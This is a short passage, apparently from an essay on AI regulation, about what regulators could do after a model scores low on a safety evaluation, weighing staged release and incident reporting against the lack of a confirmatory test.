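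The larger difficulty is deciding what should follow a low score. Toxicologists could follow up with a test on rabbits, but AI regulators have no equivalent test to settle the question. A rule that a low score could never count towards releasing a model would amount to a ban. Regulators could instead combine the score with other kinds of evidence, such as how well the safeguards withstand attack, and require the developer to release the model to a small group of users first and report incidents. Those reports would also supply some of the confirmed cases that validators lack, but they would come too late if the harm were irreversible.
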